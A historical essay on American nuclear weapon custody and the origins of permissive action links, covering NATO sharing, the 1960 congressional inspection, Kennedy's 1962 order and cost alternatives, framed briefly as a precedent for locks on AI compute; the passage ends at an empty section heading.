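# Permissive action links, the adversaries they were built to stop, and lessons for locks on AI compute

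## American nuclear weapons before the locks

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The United States developed the first ones around 1960, and in June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered them for the American weapons that supported NATO in Europe. Later controls also had to stop American officers who might act without orders, and terrorists or enemy soldiers who might capture a weapon. This history is now also relevant to AI policy, because some proposals for governing advanced AI would put a comparable lock on the chips and data centers that run it.

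No such lock existed for the first fifteen years of the nuclear age, and for most of that time there was little need for one.

### Cores kept apart from bombs

The standard early bomb was a ball of high explosive with a hollow center for a capsule of plutonium or enriched uranium. Without the capsule, the bomb could produce only an ordinary explosion, so the capsule was kept out of the bomb. In the first designs, the crew inserted it in the bomb bay after takeoff, which took about half an hour. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, calls this form of control absolute, except against people who deliberately set out to defeat it. Even they would first have had to get a capsule from the civilian who guarded it. (Sandia, in Albuquerque, designs most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, and Stevens worked there on weapon safety.)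 The bomb's batteries caused further delay, because crews had to charge them before a mission and they lasted less than a month once installed.

Congress established the civilian guard through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under the act, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a body of five civilians, made and held the weapons, and only the president could direct it to hand any over to the armed forces. The services disliked this from the start. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) describes the dispute in detail, and much of the dispute was about whether the bombs would work. In 1948 General Kenneth Nichols, who ran the military's atomic weapons organization, argued that soldiers could not rely on a weapon they had never handled, and that dividing responsibility between two organizations invited failure through confusion. Norris Bradbury,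 director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the weapons were too complicated for the military to look after. President Truman sided with the civilians that July, partly on the principle that civil authorities should hold such a weapon.

In practice, civilians had less control over the weapons than the law suggests. By 1950 one storage site had eleven AEC employees and about 500 military personnel, who guarded it and did much of the inspection and maintenance. By 1951 at least one commissioner thought AEC custody had become "an empty concept". That seems a little harsh, because as long as the capsules were stored separately, nobody could cause a nuclear explosion by stealing or misusing a bomb alone.

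### How the separation ended

The separation ended in steps, each with a military reason. In 1950 Truman let the Air Force keep bombs without their capsules in Britain, so that only the capsules would have to cross the Atlantic in a crisis. The first capsules passed to the military in 1951 and went to Guam. President Eisenhower approved further overseas deployments of capsules in 1953 and, late in 1954, a general dispersal of weapons at home and abroad, as far as military readiness required.

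From 1955 the AEC kept custody of only the largest dispersed weapons, those above 600 kilotons, or roughly forty times the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody could insert a capsule in one of these unless an AEC custodian was present and agreed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, complained that this hurt readiness. As a compromise, military officers served as the AEC's custodians at the dispersed sites from February 1957. Two years later Eisenhower ended this nominal AEC custody and gave the Department of Defense custody of every dispersed weapon, which left the AEC with a reserve in storage.

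By then designers were phasing out the capsule. They wanted more yield from scarce nuclear material, and the services wanted weapons they could use at short notice. Sealed-pit weapons, which met both needs, had the nuclear material permanently built into the explosive at the factory. They began to enter the stockpile in 1957. They carried a new kind of battery that was inert until an electrical pulse set off its chemicals and had no practical limit on its shelf life. Engineers nicknamed the result the "wooden bomb" because in theory it needed no more care than a piece of wood. Since the weapon contained everything needed for a nuclear explosion throughout its service life, custodians no longer had a separate capsule to withhold.

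Around 1956 the Strategic Air Command, which flew the long-range bombers, began keeping part of its fleet on quick-reaction alert, fueled and ready around the clock with bombs aboard. The first of these bombs still used capsules, but the capsules already sat in the mechanism that would push them into place during flight. Nobody told the AEC, which, according to Stevens, learned of the change only because the warm capsules caused reliability problems when they stayed in the mechanism for long periods.

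In January 1958, the Air Force group that reviewed weapon safety examined a new missile warhead and reported a weakness that it found in every warhead it had studied. Anyone who knew a sealed weapon's circuits could detonate it at full power with "a handful of equipment, a little time, and the intent". The group concluded that the main protection was physical security, which meant guards and fences. This was uncomfortable because the United States was preparing to put such weapons on other countries' air bases.

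### American weapons, allied crews

Under NATO nuclear sharing, American troops hold nuclear weapons on allied territory, while the ally supplies the crews and the aircraft or missiles. Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act in 1958 to allow more of this sharing, on the recommendation of its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The United States then made agreements with individual allies, and larger deployments began in early 1960. The law still required Americans to keep custody of the weapons.

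According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), the order to use a shared weapon came by two routes at the time. NATO commanders sent the mission order to the allied unit, and American commanders separately authorized the American detachment to release the weapon. The detachment handed it over only when a valid order had arrived by both routes.

On paper, then, the ally had an aircraft but no bomb until the last moment. But an aircraft on quick-reaction alert had to take off at the first warning, so its bomb was already attached. By 1960, American custody of some weapons consisted of a guard near a loaded aircraft with an allied pilot. Congressional inspectors found this alarming that December.

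The United States used the same arrangement at home. State National Guards still manned more than half of the country's active air defense units in 1969. Guardsmen were not employees of the Department of Defense, so they could not have custody of the nuclear warheads on their own Nike Hercules missiles. According to the Department of Defense history, a small federal detachment at each site controlled access to the plug that armed the warhead.

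The United States still shares nuclear weapons with allies in Europe. Majnemer's *A Nuclear Veto?* puts the number of American bombs there at about 100, in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. All have PALs, and allied crews can deliver one only after the United States authorizes its use and releases it. An allied government also has some control, since it can order its own pilots not to fly. It has less control where American crews would fly the mission, as they would with the bombs in Turkey.

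### Safety, security and use control

This history involves three kinds of protection: safety, security, and use control. Safety concerns accidents, such as a crash, a fire, a lightning strike, or a technician's mistake. Security is meant to keep unauthorized people from getting hold of a weapon. Use control covers all the measures that let authorized people use a weapon and that prevent or delay use by anyone else. People often use these terms loosely, even in official documents. A Pentagon directive of June 1960 on weapon "safety" covered accidents, deliberate launches without orders, and guarding.

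Stevens defines use control as a conditional probability, the chance that an adversary could produce a nuclear explosion once physical security has failed. In symbols:

P(unauthorized detonation) = P(adversary gets the weapon) × P(adversary can detonate it, once they have it)

Security lowers the first factor and use control lowers the second. Sharing weapons with allies made use control urgent because an allied pilot in a loaded aircraft, like an American crew, possesses the weapon as part of the job. The first factor is then already close to one, and the product depends almost entirely on the second.

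Engineers can set numerical targets for safety. The Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* gives the current ones. Before a weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it, the chance of a nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime under normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident. Use control has no such targets because, in Stevens's account, it depends on the threat, and nobody can put a meaningful probability on what a determined person will try.

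Sandia's engineers kept safety devices and use-control devices separate, and even gave them to different departments, because the two need to operate at different times. Both are essentially open switches in the circuit that arms the warhead, and both must close before it can explode. A safety switch should close as late as possible, ideally when the weapon is already on its way to the target and nobody can call it back. One common type closes only when it senses the acceleration of a launch. A use-control switch should close as soon as the crew has received and checked a valid order, so that a mistake in entering the code does not delay the mission.

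The signals differ too. Modern weapons have a safety switch that responds only to a particular pattern of electrical pulses. The pattern has to be one that lightning or a short circuit would almost never produce, but it need not be secret. A PAL code must be secret because a person may be trying to find it.

The argument about timing continued even with the hardware kept separate. The B61-5, a bomb with the improved safety switches, went on alert in Europe under old F-4 fighters that had no equipment to send the pulse pattern in flight. Stevens wanted the ground crew to send it when they entered the PAL code, which was fairly late. The Air Force instead bypassed the switch when it loaded the bomb, so the aircraft stood on alert with one of the bomb's two safety features disabled.

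### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use, and it must never go off otherwise. People in the field call this the "always/never rule".

The "always" half came first. Los Alamos originally aimed for no more than one dud in 50,000, because it had material for only a few bombs. As the stockpile grew, a committee relaxed the goal to about one in a hundred, which made the weapons much simpler to build. But "always" requires more than a working weapon. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) examines an instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's long-range nuclear forces. The command's planners also estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry out every step needed to commit the weapon. A lock adds another step, and the right code has to reach the crew in time.

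The "always" and "never" requirements conflict, because every barrier against an unwanted explosion is another part that has to give way at the right moment in a wanted one. An early mechanical safety device from the Livermore laboratory ran on a spring-wound motor and passed its development tests in ordinary air. Inside a sealed warhead there was no oxygen, the sliding metal surfaces began to drag, and the motor was too weak to move them. The safety device could then have stopped the weapon from working when it was needed. Routine checks of the stockpile caught the fault, and the repair was expensive. According to Stevens, the Navy took a long time to forgive the failure.

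Military resistance to locks therefore had a reasonable basis, whatever else motivated it. When the first coded locks were under discussion, the Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. The Department of Defense history, written long after the locks were introduced, still describes quick reaction and protection against unintended launch as incompatible. That may be too strong, since a lock can also make it acceptable to keep weapons ready in places that would otherwise be too risky. But any lock still makes a weapon less ready to use, and the people who have to accept that are often not the people who asked for the lock.

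### The two-person rule, PALs and split codes

The first answer to the insider problem was the two-person rule. Lieutenant Colonel John Rawlings, a member of the early Air Force safety groups, saw that hardware alone could not make the weapons safe enough and that safety also depended on the discipline of the people around them. Stevens credits this thinking with an important part in the rule. As the Department of Defense handbook describes it, at least two people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. Both must have passed a reliability screening, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorized. The Strategic Air Command soon applied the idea to hardware too. In 1959 it began fitting its bombers with a second switch, the "War-Peace Switch", so that another crew member had to confirm the intention to release a nuclear bomb.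 The two-person rule protects against one person acting alone, but it fails if the two collude or if one can overpower the other.

A PAL prevents a weapon from being armed, or in some systems launched, until someone enters the correct code, and it delays anyone who tries to bypass it. It does not prevent theft of the weapon or protect against accidents, and anyone who has the code can unlock it. The code is also separate from the order to use the weapon, so a unit might have one without the other.

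Split knowledge applies the two-person idea to the code by giving each of two people only part of it. Some early mechanical locks had four digits so that two people could each know two. The protection is modest, because someone who knows half the code has only 100 codes left to try, compared with 10,000 for a stranger.

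## Allied forces and the first coded locks

American officials first wanted coded locks because of their allies. An allied pilot might take off with a live bomb on impulse. An allied unit might obey its own national command when NATO had given no order, and an allied government might seize the weapons on its territory. The Americans who had custody of the weapons could perhaps have stopped a lone pilot, but they had little chance of stopping a whole unit and no chance of stopping a government.

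### The 1960 inspection

Congress suspected a problem with American custody of warheads abroad before anyone went to check. When the Eisenhower administration asked for wider nuclear sharing in 1958, its witnesses told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that Americans would keep warheads apart from allied aircraft and missiles. James Ramey, the committee's staff director, complained in a 1960 paper, *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, that practice had since drifted away from this. American warheads now sat on Thor missiles that British crews operated, under a "two-key" system in which an American officer held one of the two keys needed for launch. In Ramey's view, this gave the United States joint custody at most. No one officially told the committee about the arrangement until it asked, and the Pentagon kept classifying the system as secret after newspapers had printed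 photographs of it. Ramey also thought that the AEC and the Pentagon had developed "fictions" about custody at home, and wondered whether they were now applying them abroad.

In November and December 1960, members of the committee, led by Representative Chet Holifield, inspected fifteen weapon sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Harold Agnew, a physicist who led the weapons division at Los Alamos and later directed the laboratory, went with them as scientific adviser.

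Agnew told the story of this trip for the rest of his life. *Interview with Harold M. Agnew* (Palevsky, 2007) records a version from 2005. At one base, four allied fighter-bombers stood at five minutes' readiness, with American Mark 7 bombs hanging under them and their targets assigned. The American control over these bombs consisted of one soldier with a rifle, who was eighteen or nineteen years old. Agnew asked the soldier what his job was, and he answered that he was guarding the weapon. Agnew then asked whether he would shoot if the four pilots came out, got into their aircraft and started to do something. Agnew thought the arrangement was obviously ridiculous.

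Other versions differ in the details. Burr (2014), in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, describes Agnew's account in a Sandia documentary, in which the sentry was unsure what he would do and Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs. In another telling, the sentry says he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew tells him to shoot the bomb instead. Some accounts leave open whether this happened in Germany or Turkey. Burr thinks the base was plainly in West Germany, because Agnew remembered Iron Crosses on the aircraft. In the 2005 interview, Agnew also said that the bombs on German aircraft had upset him. These memories were recorded more than forty years later, so the dialogue may well have become more polished over time. There is little doubt about the arrangement itself, because General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, also found an armed aircraft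 in a marked area with a sentry guarding it when he visited an alert site.

The committee members finished a top secret report early in 1961. They called American custody "fictional", doubted that NATO's alert procedures complied with American law, and asked whether the United States should re-evaluate the whole alliance. They also listed six options. The two strictest were complete American possession of the weapons and a return to storing warheads apart from aircraft and missiles. Either would have made quick-reaction alert by allied crews very difficult. The two loosest were to hand the weapons to a NATO force or to individual allies. The two in between were to admit openly to joint possession or to maintain the fiction of American custody.

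The members did not include a lock among the six, but elsewhere in the report they asked for new ways to arm and disarm weapons to prevent misuse. In hindsight, this was probably the report's most useful idea. A lock would let the bombs stay on the aircraft, as the military wanted, and still give the United States some real control over their use.

The committee was hardly neutral. A State Department official remarked that many of its members had found what they hoped to find. The members also had the opposite worry, that the alliance might stop the United States from using weapons it wanted to use on its own.

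### A safety switch with a second use

By the time of the trip, Sandia already had a suitable device, which its engineer Donald Wilkes had invented for a different purpose. A safety switch triggered by the acceleration of a launch is no use in an atomic demolition munition, a nuclear charge that soldiers place by hand to destroy a target such as a bridge or tunnel. Nothing that happens to such a charge in wartime is distinctive enough for a sensor to recognize. Wilkes instead used an electromechanical switch inside the weapon that closed when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside. Stevens calls these pulses a code, but not in the cryptographic sense.

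Leon Smith and Don Cotter of Sandia described the switch to Agnew at a routine briefing in 1960. After the inspection, Agnew realized the same switch could address the committee's worry about custody. If the signal were secret, a pilot could have a bomb under the aircraft and still be unable to use it. Agnew wrote a long report on the trip, and Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, forwarded it with a cover letter proposing an electronic lock inside the weapon.

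Agnew took the idea to Cotter, who had been Sandia's project engineer for the Mark 7, and Sandia's engineers built a rough model. The two men demonstrated it to the Joint Committee. As Agnew told Palevsky, the model did not work. They had rehearsed a script in which Agnew would announce that the red light was about to come on, but the green light came on instead. So Cotter operated the device, and Agnew waited to see which light came on before explaining what it meant. They did not tell the committee, and its members were convinced.

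Agnew said in the interview that he had invented the lock, and later, more modestly, that he had conceived the idea. He thought some accounts were wrong to credit Ramey with the invention, but he credited Ramey with arranging the hearings and pushing the project through. Wilkes seems to have the best claim to the hardware. Agnew saw what it could be used for, and without Ramey the idea might not have got much further than Bradbury's letter.

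Sandia also had the advantage of starting from an existing device. According to Stevens, the laboratory often built hardware to show that something was feasible, long before any user had stated a requirement for it. This mattered a great deal for locks because the armed services, who would be the users, did not want them.

### How the first locks worked

The first type of lock had a switch in the weapon's arming circuits and a portable control box. To unlock the weapon, two custodians ran a cable from the box to the weapon and turned knobs on the box to enter the code. In the version Agnew showed Congress, the code had four digits and each custodian knew two. The box sent the code to the switch as electrical signals. Small gears and cams inside the switch then turned for between thirty seconds and two and a half minutes, and the switch closed only if the code was right. Once the switch closed,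 the crew could arm the weapon as normal.

The designers wanted the switch to be hard to reach, and they disguised its appearance and markings so that someone without the weapon's manual would not easily know what it was for. But the earliest locks were little more than an addition to the weapon's wiring, and the designers recognized that a knowledgeable person could wire around them fairly easily.

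If every wrong guess took as long as a correct entry, trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take between three and a half and seventeen days without a break. That is too long for a pilot who wants to take off within five minutes, but a government that has seized the weapon can spend the time, or have its engineers look for a bypass. The first locks were therefore a strong barrier against an allied pilot and a decent one against an allied unit, but they would mainly have delayed an allied government.

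The switch was also noisy, and Sandia's engineers realized that someone might work out the code by listening to it. They sent prototypes to the National Security Agency, the government's codebreakers, who tried for about two weeks to pick the code and failed. This did not satisfy John Kane, who worked in the same small division as Wilkes. After what Stevens describes as highly imaginative experiments in secluded buildings, Kane found a way to pick the lock. Stevens concludes that deep knowledge of small electromechanical switches may have mattered more than a tester's independence from the design.

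This first type, later called Category A, was for missiles such as the Pershing, whose crews had to unlock the warhead on the ground before launch. Category B, for bombs, worked on a similar principle but used fewer wires, so the aircrew could operate it from a controller in the cockpit. It also let people check whether a code was correct, relock the weapon, or change the code. The B43 bomb and the first version of the B61 had Category B locks.

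Many other weapons instead got a much simpler device, a mechanical combination lock. Depending on the weapon, the lock blocked the space where the crew had to insert a firing component, interrupted an electrical circuit, or prevented access to the arming controls. Nuclear artillery shells and Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles had such locks. Atomic demolition munitions did too, although their safety problem had led Wilkes to the coded switch.

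Sources differ on how long the codes were, which matters because three digits allow 1,000 combinations and five allow 100,000. For Category A, most give four digits, but some give five. For the combination locks, some describe three digits at first and four later, while others give five. Part of the disagreement may be because the sources describe different models.

### The military's objections

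The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines all opposed the locks, and so did Norstad. Agnew remembered two objections. The first was that officers took the locks to mean "you don't trust us". The services had been sensitive about this before. When Sandia began adding switches that sensed the conditions of launch, people called them "goofproofers" because they protected against handlers' mistakes. Stevens heard that the Air Force had bluntly told a Sandia manager that it had no "goof off" personnel.

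The second objection was that the code might not arrive. Agnew answered that a crew without the code was not supposed to go, and that waiting for a code was no different from waiting for someone to say "go". This seems right as long as the order and the code always arrive together. But if a headquarters was destroyed or a radio link failed after the order got through and before the code did, the crew would have a valid order and no way to carry it out. The Joint Chiefs also thought that the weapons in Europe were already safe enough, given how quickly crews had to be able to use them.

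At least one general disagreed. Major General John D. Stevenson of the Air Force, whom Agnew described as a tactical man, saw that locks would let him spread his forces out without worrying about somebody using a bomb. Without them, he had to keep his weapons under lock and key in a few places. This is an important readiness argument for locks, because dispersed weapons are harder for an enemy to destroy.

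### Three secret studies and a new name

During 1961 and the following winter, three high-level, top-secret committees studied whether American weapons in NATO needed hardware of this kind. Marvin Stern, an assistant director in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, chaired the first in the spring, and Earle Partridge, a retired Air Force general, chaired another in the summer. The third, over the winter, came under the Defense Atomic Support Agency, which managed nuclear weapons matters for the services. According to Stevens, some of the studies recommended no hardware because their members believed security measures alone were enough.

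Partridge's findings partly supported that view. According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, which reprints a briefing on declassified documents, Partridge found the safeguards adequate for weapons under American control but recommended further steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allied forces. He also noted that commanders of nuclear-armed units had instructions not to fire, or even make final preparations to fire, without specific authority from the American command in Europe. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told President Kennedy that Partridge had not focused on the security of the weapons and that the Department of Defense should look into it further.

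The distinction between American and allied units makes sense. Guards can protect a weapon in an American depot because the adversaries are outside the fence. On an allied alert base, the adversary was the pilot assigned to the aircraft, who had many armed colleagues nearby. More guards would have helped against one pilot, but holding off the host's own forces would have required something like an American garrison at every base. An instruction not to fire without authority works only if the unit is willing to follow it.

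During these studies, the services insisted on renaming the device, though its hardware stayed the same. Sandia's engineers had called it a "Prescribed Action Link". The new name, "Permissive Action Link", kept the initials and sounded less like an order from civilians. Stevens considers the change a subtle but critical reference to the arguments between civilian and military interests.

Meanwhile, Cotter and Smith gave briefings all over Washington. The equipment they demonstrated weighed about 25 pounds with its control boxes and batteries, and they carried it as hand luggage on the daily flights from Albuquerque.

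Kennedy probably did more to settle the matter than any of the studies. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified government documents, reports that he wondered whether the control of weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law". He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped further dispersals to NATO allies until planning to install PALs was under way. When officials later told the Joint Committee how dispersals would resume, they listed top priority for locks as one of the conditions. The services could no longer have more weapons in Europe without locks, so Stevenson's argument became a practical reason to accept them.

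### Fitting the locks in Europe

In June 1962, on the advice of Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, the White House formally committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those for American units (*Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962).

The AEC's laboratories and factories delivered the first modification kits for missile warheads only about seven months after the money became available. The plan began with the Jupiter, a medium-range missile the United States had supplied to Italy and Turkey, and continued with the bombs on strike aircraft and the Sergeant and Pershing missiles. Officials expected the Jupiters alone to take until the end of the year or the following fall.

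By the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, only some weapons in Europe had locks, and the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not. Turkey owned the missiles and the United States owned the warheads. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission. Control over the missiles still depended on Americans on the spot following orders, much as control over the fighter-bombers had depended on Agnew's sentry.

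The National Security Council gave the program the highest national priority in March 1963 (*Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963). Cotter and Smith went to Europe to work out with American officers who would hold the codes and how the codes would reach the units. Two other Sandia engineers, Ken Flynn and Gene Ives, took over when the locks' batteries and battery chargers began to cause reliability problems.

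These problems strengthened the military's objections. Some officers deeply resented the locks. They felt that civilians had forced the hardware on them and that it put their missions at risk. Stevens thinks Flynn and Ives eased some of this resentment by being there, helping to solve the problems, and sending information back to Sandia for design changes. The resentment never quite went away, and Stevens still met it among retired officers.

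Full coverage took much longer than the early pace suggested. In 1974 an armed quarrel broke out between two members of NATO, presumably Greece and Turkey, which came close to war over Cyprus that summer. The US secretary of defense learned that many of the tactical nuclear weapons in the region had no PALs, and that some military commanders in the two countries wanted to get hold of those weapons. This was the danger that the committee had described in 1961, except that the ally's likely target was another ally. There is no sign that anyone seized a weapon, but PALs can't be the reason in the case of weapons that had none.

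According to one account, the deployment of PALs was finished two years after this scare, which would mean 1976. According to another, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks in 1981. The two accounts probably count different things. In its broad sense, "PAL" includes mechanical combination locks, but official lists often put those under a separate heading and use the term only for coded switches, such as Categories A and B. If so, every weapon in Europe had some kind of coded lock by 1976, but about half still had the simplest kind five years later.

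That reading fits the types of weapon involved. The weapons with combination locks were artillery shells, demolition munitions and short-range missiles, which made up a large part of the stockpile in Europe. But it is an inference, and the 1976 date may be too early. Mechanical locks were still in use in 1987.

A combination lock is enough to stop a soldier who acts on impulse, and it would slow down a unit. It gives much less protection against people who have taken the weapon away and have tools and time. In the early 1960s, Sandia and Livermore began work on locks that would disable a weapon if someone tampered with them, but a weapon with only a combination lock lacked this protection.

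### The position in Europe today

The battlefield weapons and their mechanical locks have since left Europe, where only B61 bombs with PALs remain. An allied pilot today therefore faces a much better lock than the one Agnew demonstrated, and there are far fewer bombs to protect.

The locks enforce only the American veto. Allies have some formal say over nuclear use. NATO's stated policy is that a nuclear mission needs approval from its Nuclear Planning Group, which includes every member except France, as well as authorization from the American president and the British prime minister. Some hosts also negotiated their own agreements. Majnemer quotes a 1962 agreement between the United States and Italy that required both governments to consent to any decision to use the weapons stationed in Italy. But no Italian official has to enter a code before an American crew can use a bomb.

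Italy could use the more practical veto, refusing to fly, at only one of its two bases. Italian aircraft would carry the estimated 10 to 15 bombs at Ghedi, but American aircraft would carry the 20 to 30 at Aviano. To prevent the use of the Aviano bombs, Italy would have to close its airspace or obstruct American forces on the base. Majnemer considers it unclear whether a host would be willing or able to do either.

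Turkey falls between the two. Its air base at Incirlik holds an estimated 20 to 30 of the bombs, but Turkey does not let the United States permanently station the aircraft that would deliver them. In a crisis, the aircraft would have to fly in to collect the bombs, or the United States would have to move the bombs elsewhere first. The PALs make it hard for Turkey to use the bombs without American consent, but they would not help the United States remove the bombs if Turkey refused to let them leave.

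## The 1962 decision and its four threats

On June 6, 1962, Kennedy issued National Security Action Memorandum 160, a four-paragraph directive ordering locks on all nuclear weapons in NATO commands. In it, he also asked the secretary of defense for an installation schedule and the AEC for urgent research on more capable locks.

Kennedy did not say in the order whom the locks were supposed to stop. The best evidence is the attached memorandum, which Wiesner, his science adviser, had sent him on May 29. Kennedy had asked for a technical review of what equipment was available, how soon the AEC could install it, and how much money to request from Congress. Wiesner found that this raised the more basic question of what the locks were meant to achieve.

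### Four objectives

Wiesner listed four things that a lock might do, each technically harder than the one before:

1. protect weapons against "an individual psychotic"
2. meet the legal and political requirements of American control
3. prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat
4. make sure that nobody could use a weapon that an organized group or a foreign power had seized by force

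Wiesner used "an individual psychotic" to mean a mentally ill person acting alone, and he thought existing measures already dealt with this threat at least in part. He did not name the measures, but Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), a report written with the help of Los Alamos and Livermore, describes those in use eight months earlier. These included the two-person rule, wires and seals on critical switches, and authentication procedures that needed more than one person. Sandia's engineers warned that such measures were not necessarily as effective against deliberate acts as against mistakes, because someone acting deliberately wants the weapon to explode.

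Wiesner expected the available locks to give "probably decisive" protection against such a person. That seems fair, since someone acting alone has little time before others notice. The engineers also suggested that a coded control could serve the purpose of the two-person rule in a weapon system that one person operates, such as a single-seat fighter.

American control differs from the other objectives because it is not directed at a particular adversary. Wiesner said that the legal and political questions were outside his review, but other officials had already discussed them with Congress. The *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) records a meeting on May 1 about the decision to resume sending nuclear weapons to Europe for allied forces. Until the previous year there had been about 500 such warheads, and the plan was to have roughly 1,580 by July. The shipments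 would not be delayed until locks were available. When a committee aide asked whether the government would publicly explain its custody of bombs on alert aircraft, he was told that it had done so in general terms and that more detail would be undesirable, at least until the locks had made American custody more effective.

So the officials knew that their claim to custody was weak, and they expected locks to strengthen it. It is less clear whether a lock could satisfy the law. Representative Chet Holifield raised this problem at a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that September. The Atomic Energy Act used the words "transfer" and "possession" and never mentioned "custody". An ally with a locked bomb under its aircraft arguably still possesses the bomb, even if it can't use it. Holifield thought Congress should consider changing the law, because the alternative was to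 let the military's procedures develop into "an illegal fiction".

The objective about crisis and combat concerns soldiers who may be sane. Sandia's engineers had in mind crews who acted on faulty local intelligence or misjudged a nearby nuclear accident, presumably by taking it for an attack. According to *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, a memorandum to Kennedy from the fall of 1961, General Norstad had a related fear that units at the front might feel impelled to fire their nuclear weapons before the enemy could destroy or capture them.

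Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised Kennedy on NATO, raised a broader concern. Without effective safeguards, he argued, the United States would be less able to keep a conventional war from turning nuclear, or to limit its nuclear strikes if it made any. This was pressing in 1961, during the Berlin crisis. It applied to American units as much as to allied ones, since a loyal American crew that fired too early could also ruin the president's strategy.

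Wiesner wrote that the available equipment would "certainly deter" forces in this position. He was right to write "deter" rather than "prevent", but "certainly" may be too strong. General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, visited the laboratories in 1962 and reported in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962) that Sandia's lock would delay someone capable of taking the warhead apart by two to four hours. Trying every code would take much longer, a matter of days. Most crews under attack would have neither the hours nor the skill to take a warhead apart, but a unit cut off for a day that included someone who maintained warheads might have both.

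A few hours would hardly matter to a government that had seized a weapon. Wiesner accepted that the available locks could not fully meet this threat, and that doing so would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. Livermore was working on a more ambitious system, but it was several years away and would fit only new weapons. Taylor said its designers were considering an ally that seized a weapon, a mentally ill person who tried to fire one, a saboteur who wanted to set one off or ruin it, and a thief who stole an entire weapon.

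Taylor also noticed that the scientists at both laboratories had set their own objectives, because nobody had given them any. The scientists needed to know how well the locks had to perform, how soon the government wanted them, which weapons they were for, and where in the chain of command the codes would be. Wiesner's list covered part of this. He analyzed the best equipment that the AEC could install quickly, but left Kennedy to choose among the four objectives.

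### Five programs and their costs

The AEC recommended coded electromechanical switches for aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles. Some bombs could not easily take a switch, so as a stopgap a combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug, a removable part the weapon needed to work. The plugs for these bombs, the Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles, and the eight-inch artillery shell would go into safes that could destroy their contents. This restored a little of the protection that separate capsules had given, since custodians again had a part to withhold. But a plug was presumably much easier to replace than a plutonium capsule.

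The number of weapons to lock depended on three policy choices. Kennedy could lock every weapon or only the most critical ones, meaning those with high yield, long range and a quick reaction time. He could include American forces or limit the program to allies, and he could include or leave out the weapons in Britain. At Wiesner's request, the AEC estimated the cost and finish date of five combinations, each as a crash program. Costs are in 1962 dollars.

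| Program | Weapons covered | Installation complete | Total cost | Spending in fiscal 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert (four aircraft per squadron) | June 1963 | $2.9 million | $2.9 million |
| Alternative II | All weapons assigned to allied NATO forces, except those for British aircraft and missiles based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million | $7.8 million |
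| Alternative III | All weapons assigned to allied NATO forces, including the British ones | December 1963 | $10.2 million | $8.7 million |
| Alternative IV | Alternative III plus American weapons committed and dispersed to NATO, except those for American forces based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million | $10.7 million |
| Alternative V | Alternative IV plus American weapons in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million | $10.7 million |

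The last digit of the largest total is hard to read in the surviving copies of the White House document. But $23.4 million fits well with the $23.3 million that the administration then requested from Congress, a figure Holifield mentioned in September. The request was supposed to cover the program's full cost, so it also confirms that the administration was asking for money for Alternative V.

With Alternative III, Kennedy could have locked every weapon assigned to an ally by December 1963 for $10.2 million. Alternative V also included American forces, which added eight months and $13.2 million, making it about 2.3 times as expensive.

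More than 60 percent of the extra money was for American weapons on carriers and in Britain, one of America's closest and most stable allies. These were the American weapons that were hardest for an ally to reach. Adding American weapons outside Britain, as in Alternative IV, cost $5 million and took three more months. Adding those in Britain and on carriers cost another $8.2 million and took another five months.

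The choice probably looked cheaper at the time than these totals suggest. In the first budget year, Alternative V required only $2 million more than Alternative III, and no more than Alternative IV. The AEC could also include American weapons without delaying the locks for allied ones by installing the allied locks first. Wiesner described the cost of the whole program as relatively small and told Kennedy he could decide on policy grounds alone.

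The military was more worried about readiness than about money. Wiesner believed that people now generally agreed the equipment was too simple to make the weapons less reliable. That left the old objection that the code might not arrive. General Lyman Lemnitzer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and about to take over from Norstad, repeated it to the Joint Committee, saying that communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous". Holifield shared this concern. At one base, the committee's inspectors had found that contact with Norstad in Paris depended on commercial and local telephone lines.

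Wiesner answered that commanders could hold the code at any level and could release it to the American custodian in the field if necessary. Releasing it to the custodian would make the weapon as ready as before but give up most of the protection.

In 1961, Sandia Corporation had also warned that a system of coded control might give the enemy, or subversives working for it, a way to disable a significant part of the American nuclear force. This is a reason for caution about locking every weapon, because failure or sabotage of the code system would then affect American weapons as well as allied ones.

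### Why the Davy Crockett had no lock

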